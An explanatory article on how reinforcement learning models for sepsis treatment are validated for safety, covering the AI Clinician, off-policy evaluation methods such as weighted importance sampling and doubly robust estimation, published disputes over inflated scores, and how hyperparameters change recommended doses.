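# Safety validation of reinforcement learning models for clinical decision-making

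## What is a clinical reinforcement learning model, and when is it unsafe?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that together earn the highest possible score. A clinical RL model learns from the records of past patients which treatment to recommend at each stage of an illness, taking into account how a dose given now changes the patient's condition a few hours later. Researchers have built such models for insulin dosing, chemotherapy and mechanical ventilation, and sepsis has become the field's usual test case. Safety validation assesses whether following a model's recommendations would harm patients.

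### Sepsis and its treatment

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. *Rewards and reprimands* (Festor and Komorowski, University of York, 2022) describes intravenous fluids as sterile salty water that keeps up the volume of the blood. Vasopressors are drugs that squeeze the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and raises the risk of organ failure, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

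Between those extremes, nobody is sure of the right dose. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the international guidelines, recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) and rates the evidence as moderate. It also suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, on evidence it rates as low. If the organs still lack blood after that, it accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid, depending on the patient. RL researchers hope to resolve this uncertainty, but it can also make it hard to say that a model's recommendation is wrong.

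### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Suppose a model recommends a treatment for an intensive care patient every four hours. The *state* summarises the patient's condition at that moment, using vital signs, laboratory results and similar measurements. The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The *behaviour policy* is the unwritten pattern of treatment followed by the clinicians whose decisions appear in the patient records.

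The *reward* is the number a model is trained to maximize, for example +100 when a patient survives. Developers choose the reward, and a careless choice can harm patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model rewarded only for meeting blood pressure targets. Such a model might overdose patients on vasopressors, which would improve their readings at first but cause lasting harm.

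Since rewards can arrive at any point in a stay, the model needs a way to add them up. The *return* is their sum, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of +100 for survival at the eighteenth four-hour step (the end of the third day) adds 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84.3, to the return. With γ = 0.5, the same reward would add less than 0.001, and the return would depend almost entirely on rewards in the next few hours.

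The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the model's estimate of the total future reward if the patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy decides everything afterwards. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s′ is the state four hours later, the maximum runs over all treatments a′ available in that state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far a single observation moves the estimate.

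Suppose the current Q-value of a moderate vasopressor dose in some state is 40. The records contain a patient who received that dose and four hours later was in a state where the best treatment has a Q-value of 60. The reward for that step was 0 because the patient was still in intensive care. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket is 0 + 0.99 × 60 − 40 = 19.4, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 41.94. If the patient had died instead, with a reward of −100 and no next state, the bracket would have been −140 and the estimate would have dropped to 26. Over many thousands of these updates, deaths and survivals affect the Q-values of earlier and earlier states, from the last hours of a stay back to the first. The learned policy then picks the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

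Much of the danger comes from the maximum in the formula. It selects the treatment with the highest estimate, even if hardly any patients in the records received that treatment in that state. An estimate based on two or three patients can be far too high by chance, and the update carries that error into the estimates for earlier states.

A program learning to play a game corrects this kind of mistake when it tries the overrated move, loses, and lowers its estimate. Clinical models mostly can't learn this way, because trying out possibly harmful doses would expose patients to risks that are unjustifiable outside a formal trial (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*). Developers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from past records only. Most testing is offline too. Of 50 healthcare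 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their models on historical data alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective human trial.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known clinical RL model, the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Its design became a template for later studies. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 RL studies of sepsis, including the AI Clinician, and 11 of the 13 use its four-hour time steps.

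The data came from two American databases used throughout this field. MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) holds anonymised records of 61,532 admissions to six intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers with the right credentials can use it freely, and some newer studies use its successor, MIMIC-IV. The eICU Research Institute database, owned by Philips, covers more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 units across the United States. Access to the full database is restricted, but researchers can use a sample of over 200,000 stays, called the eICU Collaborative Research Database.

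Komorowski and colleagues developed the model on 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions with sepsis and kept 79,073 admissions from the Philips database for the final test. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival and the model would have learned spurious patterns from them. They also excluded 331 of the 459 Philips units because their records were patchy.

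For each patient, they extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs and laboratory values, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this record into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. Two more states represented death and discharge. A patient can move to a different group every four hours, and all patients in the same group get the same recommendation, even if they differ in ways the 48 variables don't capture.

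There are 25 possible actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, the lowest level means none, and the other four divide the non-zero doses in the records into quarters. The top fluid level is more than 530 mL in four hours, and the top vasopressor level is more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one. The four-hour step, the 750 states, the dose levels, the reward and the discount factor are all *hyperparameters* in the broad sense, settings that the developers fix before training.

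Because there were so few states and actions, the team could compute the best policy directly, without Q-learning. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each dose combination, and turned the counts into probabilities. An algorithm called policy iteration then used these probabilities to find the policy. It starts with a random action for each state, calculates the value of those actions, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes.

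The counts were low. There are 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and dose, and the 13,666 training admissions, with at most about 18 steps each, supply fewer than 250,000 decisions. That is an average of at most about 13 per combination, and clinicians choose some doses more often than others. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times and limited the model to treatments that clinicians had given relatively often.

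They trained 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions and a different clustering. They scored each model on the remaining 20% by *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating from old records how a new policy would have performed. Their method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the new policy. They resampled the patients many times to estimate how much each score might vary by chance, then kept the model with the highest 95% lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of its performance.

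On the Philips patients, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's, on a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the model's policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

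If +100 stands for a survivor and −100 for a death, an average of 84.5 corresponds to roughly 8 deaths per 100 patients, or fewer once discounting is included. The recorded hospital mortality in that group was 16.4%. A policy that halved deaths from sepsis would be remarkable because, as Komorowski and colleagues note, attempts at new treatments had uniformly failed for a decade or more. They wrote that the model needed prospective evaluation in clinical trials, and other researchers have since questioned how reliable this kind of estimate is.

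### Three meanings of "unsafe"

People may call a clinical reinforcement learning model unsafe for any of three reasons: a recommendation breaches accepted care, the policy leads to worse average outcomes than the clinicians' decisions, or a recommendation cannot be evaluated from the data. A test that detects one of these faults can miss the others.

The most familiar fault is a *breach of accepted care*, a recommendation that a competent clinician would reject on sight. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which several of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote, lists four such cases for sepsis. One is giving no vasopressor and hardly any fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Another is giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who has normal blood pressure and already carries more than ten litres of excess fluid.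 The original AI Clinician had no fixed rule against obviously dangerous doses. It chose doses using only the survival reward, so it could recommend a dangerous one if the records happened to favour it for some patient states.

Evaluators can look for this fault with hazard tests, which check recommendations against written rules, or with reviews in which clinicians read the recommendations case by case. Neither method requires data on what happened to the patient afterwards, so both are practical before anyone uses the model. They work best in extreme cases. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a pressure that would be too high for others. Because the guideline evidence on fluids is weak, a rule strict enough to catch every bad dose would also forbid some good ones.

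A model can pass every such check and still have a *worse average outcome* than the clinicians it learned from. The fault is in the policy as a whole, since each dose may look reasonable while the sequence of doses leads to deaths. Frost and colleagues produced examples in a diabetes simulator, where they tested models on 30 virtual patients. Every model they trained on data cut into four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data, although evaluation on those same records had predicted that they would do better.

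Off-policy evaluation estimates this fault, and experiments in a simulator can test for it to the extent that the simulator resembles real patients. Only a controlled trial measures it directly. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. Because nobody acts on the recommendations, a silent trial cannot establish whether the model has this fault. It does show what the model would have recommended for today's patients, so it can reveal breaches of accepted care that did not appear in tests on old records. Monitoring after deployment has to check for both faults.

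A policy that does better than clinicians on average, and so counts as safe in this sense, may still harm some of the patients it treats. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines the harm rate as the probability, among patients in a given state, that the chosen treatment turns out worse than a named alternative. It illustrates the problem with four invented patients who each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery first and medication second gives 29 points and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

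The number is clearly defined but hard to estimate, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment and the records therefore never show the same patient's outcomes under each. Li and colleagues have to assume how closely those two outcomes are related, and they advise trying a range of assumptions. By contrast, an ordinary trial can, at least in principle, estimate an average.

In the third sense of "unsafe", a model makes an *unsupported recommendation*, whose effect nobody can estimate from the data. *Support* is the set of state and treatment combinations that occur often enough in the records for a meaningful estimate. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a simulated sepsis ward with 713 patient states and the usual 25 dose combinations.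 Only 2,238 of the 17,825 possible state and treatment pairs, about one in eight, appeared more than 20 times in the records. For all the others, the benchmark has to use an invented result.

Which policies look safe depends on the outcomes assumed for rare actions. By default, the ICU-Sepsis benchmark gives a rare action the average effect of the common actions in the same state, and a policy that picks doses at random then achieves a survival rate of 0.78, the same as the clinicians. If the software is instead set to make every rare action lead to death, the random policy's survival rate falls to 0.01. The clinicians' rate also falls, to 0.42, because in this benchmark they have nearly an even chance of giving at least one rare treatment during a stay. Yet an unusual dose may have been right for an unusual patient. A recommendation is "unsafe" in this sense when the records give no grounds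 for trusting it, even if they also give no grounds for thinking it harmful.

To test for this fault, researchers count how often each recommended treatment occurs in comparable patients. They also report the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range of possible values for every policy instead of a single score, to show how much of the result depends on invented outcomes.

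Developers can also try to prevent unsupported recommendations during training, with *conservative offline methods*. Three names come up constantly:

- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) rules out treatments that clinicians would have been unlikely to choose in that state.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the Q-values of treatments that lie outside the training data.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns its values only from treatments that the records contain.

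All three keep a policy closer to what clinicians did. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against treating this as proof of clinical safety. For example, Festor and colleagues found in the MIMIC-III records that clinicians had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of the decision points where blood pressure was very low. A recommendation to do the same would be among the best supported in the data, but it would still breach accepted care.

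## How is a treatment policy judged from old patient records?

Developers use off-policy evaluation (OPE) to judge a new policy by the outcomes of past patients, whose treatments were chosen by clinicians rather than by the policy. They can reweight these patients to resemble patients treated under the new policy, train a model to predict the policy's results, or combine the two methods. Developers also use these estimates to choose between hyperparameter settings, so an evaluation error can change which model they select.

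### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* works because clinicians treat similar patients differently. Some past patients received, more or less by chance, the treatment the new policy would have recommended, and their outcomes are evidence about the policy. To use that evidence, the evaluator has to estimate how likely clinicians were to give each treatment in each patient state, because the records show only the treatment each patient received. Sun and Tang, for instance, found the most similar patient states in the data and calculated how often each dose was given in them.

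For every decision in a patient's stay, the evaluator then divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would. If the policy gives a certain dose 90% of the time in a state where clinicians give it 30% of the time, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the ratios over the whole stay gives the patient's weight:

wᵢ = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

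Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy. A patient whose treatment was typical of the new policy but unusual among clinicians gets a large weight and represents the many patients who would have received that treatment under the new policy.

Ordinary importance sampling (IS) multiplies each patient's return Gᵢ by the weight and divides the total by the number of patients, n. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

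IS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / n

WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose five patients have weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the return is +100 for survival and −100 for death. If the first patient and two of the others survived, the weighted returns add up to 1,000. IS divides this by 5 and gives 200, twice the highest possible return. WIS divides it by 14 and gives about 71. If the first patient had died instead, the WIS estimate would have been about −71, so that one patient's outcome determines whether the policy appears good or bad.

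*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) explains that IS is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off, especially when stays are long. WIS is biased but consistent, so its error shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. Most clinical studies accept this bias because WIS estimates vary less.

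Both methods require *overlap*, which means that wherever the new policy would choose a treatment, clinicians must sometimes have chosen it too. Both also need accurate estimates of how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and a patient state that includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The last condition probably fails for the MIMIC-III sepsis data, according to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), because clinicians probably acted on information that the database lacks.

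### Effective sample size

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always recommend the same treatment in a given state. A patient whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation even once has a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate.

The share of patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. Suppose clinicians choose the policy's treatment with probability 0.8 at each of 18 four-hour steps. Then about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸) would match at every step, or about 54 out of 3,000. If the probability is 0.5, the chance of a full match falls to about 1 in 262,000, and a database of 3,000 patients would most likely contain none.

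The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much information is left after weighting:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When all weights are equal, the ESS is the number of patients. The 54 matching patients above would all have the same weight, so their ESS would be 54. For the five patients with weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ESS is 14² / 104, or about 1.9, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from two patients.

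Researchers can keep the ESS from collapsing, but these methods have drawbacks. Sun and Tang softened their policies before testing them, so that the softened policy follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise does what clinicians would do. One mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of by zero. However, the resulting score is for the softened policy, not the one that would advise doctors. Sun and Tang also capped each patient's total weight, at about 690 for an 18-step stay, which stops a single patient from dominating the result but adds bias. Dividing time into shorter steps makes the estimate more erratic, since there are more ratios to multiply.

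A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size (ESS) should be at least 10% of the number of patients. Large databases can fall far short of this. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a stroke registry study of 44,894 patients, the ESS was 93.6, or 0.21%.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights altogether. It trains a model to predict the return of a fixed policy, using almost the same update as Q-learning. Q-learning assumes that the best-looking treatment will follow at the next step. FQE assumes that the policy under test will choose it:

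Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

In the earlier Q-learning example, a patient moved to a state where the best treatment had a Q-value of 60. If the policy under test would pick a treatment with a Q-value of 45 there, the FQE target is 0 + 0.99 × 45, or 44.55. The evaluator calculates a target like this for every recorded step, fits the model to the targets, recalculates them with the updated model, and repeats until the values barely change. The policy's estimated value is the average predicted value over the patients' first states.

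FQE can use every patient, including those whose treatment never matched the policy, because it learns from single steps and chains them together. However, its predictions have to be right for the treatments the policy would choose. If clinicians rarely gave those treatments in similar states, the model has to extrapolate, and the calculation doesn't show when this happens. FQE also depends on a state that captures everything relevant about the patient, and any distortion from dividing the records into time steps carries over into its estimates.

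### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust (DR) estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is:

DR = V̂(s) + [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × [r − Q̂(s, a)]

V̂(s) is the predicted return under the new policy, and Q̂(s, a) is the predicted return for the treatment the patient received. The last bracket is the model's error for that patient.

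Suppose the new policy always gives a certain dose, clinicians give it half the time, and the patients who get it have a true average return of 40. The model wrongly predicts 60. For patients who received the dose, the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the average correction is 2 × (40 − 60) = −40. For the rest, the ratio is zero, so there is no correction. The correction averages −20 over all patients, which brings the estimate down from 60 to the correct value of 40. If the model had correctly predicted 40, its errors would have averaged zero, and the estimate would have been correct even with wrong ratios.

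The method is called "doubly" robust because it works if either the clinicians' probabilities or the outcome model is accurate. To cover a whole stay, the evaluator works backwards from the last decision, adding the discounted estimate for the next step to each reward. A weighted version, WDR, normalises the weights as WIS does.

Both forms are still limited by the shortage of matching patients. The correction uses importance weights, so its quality also depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out. In practice, both the probabilities and the outcome model may be wrong. They usually come from the same records and patient description, so a missing variable can make both inaccurate.

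### Trying the estimators on sepsis patients

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested how these methods behave on data from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. They randomly split the patients into training and test sets, learned a policy from the first, and estimated its value on the second. They did this 50 times with four estimators, two based on importance sampling and two doubly robust. They also calculated a purely model-based estimate.

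The unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. The model-based estimate was steady but far too optimistic. Mortality among these patients was 21%, which, after discounting, gives the clinicians' policy a value of about 30. A value of about 50 would mean that nobody died. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require zero deaths and patients' stays to be roughly half as long.

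The weighted estimators gave more believable numbers, so the team used them to compare the learned policy with the clinicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment. With WDR, the learned policy seemed to do better than the clinicians' policy. But all four policies had similar median values and wide spreads, and WDR estimates retain some of the model's overestimation. The advantage disappeared when the team switched to a weighted estimator that used no model.

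Gottesman and colleagues drew on this experience in their 2019 guidelines, which list three questions for readers of an RL study. One is whether the model had access to all the variables that influenced clinicians' decisions. Severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier and still die more often, so a model without data on how ill they were may learn that early fluids do harm. No statistical test can confirm that the list of variables is complete, so the 2018 paper advises asking clinicians whether the patient state lacks anything they would need.

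Another question is "How big was that big data, really?" In one of the team's analyses, a test group of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen, because few had received the treatments the new policy would choose. Those few may also differ from the rest, for example by being less ill. The effective sample size is larger when the new policy stays close to what clinicians already do, so the guidelines conclude that old records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments.

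A policy that scores well on old records may still not behave as intended on future patients. Even a perfect evaluation can't reveal that a recording error distorted the reward, or that the hospital's treatment standards will have changed a year later. The guidelines recommend examining the treatments the policy chooses as well as its score.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's high score was a WIS estimate. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that this method had inflated the score. They started from a figure in the original paper showing that a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Since withholding all treatment from patients with sepsis is plainly dangerous, they suspected that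 the evaluation was flawed.

They attribute this to WIS giving hardly any weight to patients whom the AI would have treated differently. Some very sick patients die despite good care. Their deaths count against the clinicians but barely affect the AI's score if the AI would have chosen a different treatment. A policy can therefore score higher by departing from the clinicians' choices in the hardest cases.

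In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 60 are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 5% of them die. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 40% of them die. Overall mortality is 19%, so the clinicians' value is +62. Only the 60 mildly ill patients match the zero-drug policy, and WIS gives it +90. The formula produces this estimate even though overlap has failed completely, because no severely ill patient went untreated.

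Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the model, using one-hour steps and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Mortality in this group was 40%. The best AI policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%. Yet in the one patient for whom they plotted its recommendations, the policy advised no treatment for much of a period when blood pressure was below the 65 mm Hg target.

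The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the zero-drug score was meaningless, because WIS discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest. But they denied that this bias had affected their own policy's score. They argued that a policy that benefited from the bias would recommend no drugs, whereas the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

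They also objected to the re-creation because it used a different model and a small part of the original data. It also left out patients who had not needed both drugs, although deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest parts of the job. They called the single patient "cherry-picked" and noted that the real clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Some unrecorded circumstance probably explained that.

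These objections to the re-creation are fair, and one patient proves little, but the pattern had appeared before. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with no recorded deaths.

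The reply also leaves the main statistical problem unresolved. The patients whose treatment happens to match a policy may be unrepresentative, even if that policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do and so is not the zero-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment. This gives some protection against bizarre single doses but very little over a whole stay, because even a 50% chance of agreement at each step leaves about one match in 262,000 patients.

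The two sides were closer on the practical question than their tone suggested. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and repeated that it needed prospective testing. Other researchers gave up on off-policy evaluation (OPE). *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) reports no OPE scores for its sepsis policy, on the grounds that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well.

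### Random policies that beat clinicians

The zero-drug result suggests a simple check, which is to score some obviously bad policies and see whether the evaluation method ranks them below the clinicians. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis patients using nine measures, three rewards and 13 patient groups, for a total of 17,550 evaluation experiments. Five policies were naive, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses. Four came from RL algorithms, and one imitated clinicians.

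Some naive policies scored better than trained ones. One of the three rewards was based on NEWS2, a bedside score of how ill a patient is, and gave returns below zero, where values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average return was −4.39. The WIS estimate for random dosing was −3.84, better than the clinicians' return and the estimates for the policies trained with CQL, IQL and BCQ. The best score, −3.78, went to another naive policy, whose doses almost never matched the clinicians'.

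Doubly robust estimation did no better on this test. It scored the maximum-dose policy at −0.19, apparently a huge improvement on the clinicians, and scored every other policy above the clinicians too. With a different reward, the RL policies generally did beat the naive ones, so this failure doesn't always occur. But an evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, and readers can't tell either if the study leaves out naive policies.

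Luo and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the estimated behaviour policy. A rare treatment has a small probability in the denominator of the ratio, so a small error in that probability changes the ratio substantially. If clinicians really give a dose 4% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the ratio is four times too large. The model also estimated these small probabilities least accurately. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, made the largest weights larger.

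They recommend including naive policies and a model that imitates clinicians in every study, to find out whether RL adds anything. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, later used a check against naive policies to help select the evaluation method in a study of insulin dosing. Such a check screens out estimators that fail conspicuously, but it can't establish that the remaining ones are accurate for a plausible policy.

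### Current practice and agreement between estimators

WIS is still widely used. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients and calculates a confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap repeatedly draws patients at random from the data and recalculates the score, so the interval shows how much the score could vary depending on which patients happened to be in the test group. The interval does not include errors from missing variables, and resampling does not add new patients whose treatment matched the policy.

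Other studies report several estimators side by side. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, the WIS and FQE estimates varied substantially, and the confidence intervals of the competing methods overlapped. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) found that the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians' policy on WIS, FQE and WDR, by 0.58, 0.66 and 0.30 points respectively. But the estimated value of the clinicians' policy was 8.60 with WIS and 17.76 with FQE. Only the clinicians' value can be calculated directly from the records, as the average return of the patients they treated. Because the two estimates of it differ by about nine points, an advantage of less than one point is hard to trust, even though all three estimators show it.

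The most detailed recent example concerns a policy built around a large language model. Such models normally answer in free text, but OPE needs the exact probability of every treatment to calculate the importance ratio. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) restricted the model's output to five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels, so they could read off a probability for each of the 25 combinations.

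Their system, R-LLMC, first trains the language model to imitate clinicians. At each decision, it draws eight proposals from the model. A separately trained Q-value model ranks them, giving preference to treatments on which its two internal estimates roughly agree, and the highest-ranked proposal becomes the recommendation. The probability that treatment a wins is:

π(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

F(a) is the chance that a single proposal ranks no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it ranks strictly lower. If the language model proposes the top-ranked treatment 20% of the time, the system recommends it with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

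The policy can therefore be computed exactly, but it may still be hard to evaluate. If clinicians chose that treatment 20% of the time, the ratio would be about 4.2, and ten such steps in a row would give a patient a weight of more than a million. Pei and colleagues limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, then tested the system on 500 MIMIC-III patients. Returns range from −1 for death to +1 for survival.

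| Policy | DR estimate | FQE estimate | ESS (out of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without imitation training | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Q-value policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

R-LLMC was the only policy in this comparison that beat the clinicians on both estimates. Its advantage on the doubly robust (DR) estimate was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The limits changed 47% of the ratios. Even a simple model that only imitated clinicians had an ESS of 2.46, because small differences from the estimated behaviour policy multiply over a stay.

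The two estimates also differ more than they appear to. With about 9.6 decisions per patient and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy under which nobody died would score about 0.92. By a rough conversion from that score, both estimates for R-LLMC imply lower mortality than the recorded 15.2%, but the DR estimate implies about 2% and the FQE estimate about 13%.

Pei and colleagues consider agreement between DR and FQE more informative than either estimate alone, because DR can fail through extreme weights and FQE through bad extrapolation. The table somewhat supports this view. For random doses, FQE gave a respectable 0.395 with a narrow interval, while DR gave a value below the lowest possible return. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, and an evaluator who had calculated only FQE would have missed the conflict.

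Agreement between the DR and FQE estimates is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that something is wrong. DR starts from the same predictions that FQE uses, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, so the two estimates are not independent. When DR's correction relies on about two patients, it can do little to reveal an error in those predictions. Both methods also use the same records, rewards and patient states. If doctors treated some patients differently for a reason that nobody recorded, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. Agreement therefore makes an error specific to one method less likely, and it is stronger evidence when the ESS is high and the methods share fewer parts.

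A second test in the same study had much better overlap. For 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until the ESS on validation patients reached at least 10% at every time step. R-LLMC still scored higher on both estimators, but its DR advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval that includes zero (−0.043 to 0.172). Better overlap may not be the only reason for the drop, because the patients were also sicker, the policy chose only vasopressor doses, and blending pulls any policy towards the clinicians. Still, the large advantage appeared only in the test where almost no patients matched the policy.

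## How do hyperparameters change what the model recommends?

Before training a clinical RL model, developers decide what the patient state contains, which reward to maximise, how much weight to give later rewards, which network to use and how long to train it. Most of these decisions have several reasonable options, and choosing between them can greatly change the doses the model recommends.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) measured how hyperparameters change a model's treatment recommendations for sepsis. The study used the records of 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, covering up to 72 hours in intensive care. The model chose among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It was a dueling double deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values.

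The baseline version used one-hour steps, and its state included the total dose of each drug so far. Its reward at each step was the drop in the patient's predicted log-odds of dying within 30 days. If the predicted risk fell from 20% to 15%, for example, the reward was about 0.35.

The team then changed one setting at a time and trained each version five times from different random starting points. For most versions, they kept the policy with the highest weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimate. They compared versions by how often each policy recommended each dose for the test patients, because they didn't trust such estimates enough to compare versions by score. The table gives the main results as shares of time steps, with the average WDR estimate in the last column.

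| Policy | No vasopressor | Top vasopressor level | No fluid | Top fluid level | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84% | 4% | 60% | 10% | – |
| Baseline (LSTM network) | 40% | 16% | 68% | 13% | 2.9 |
| GRU network | 23% | 17% | 61% | 8% | 3.6 |
| LSTM without past treatment | 0% | 13% | under 0.1% | 38% | 3.7 |
| GRU without past treatment | 1% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 9.8 |
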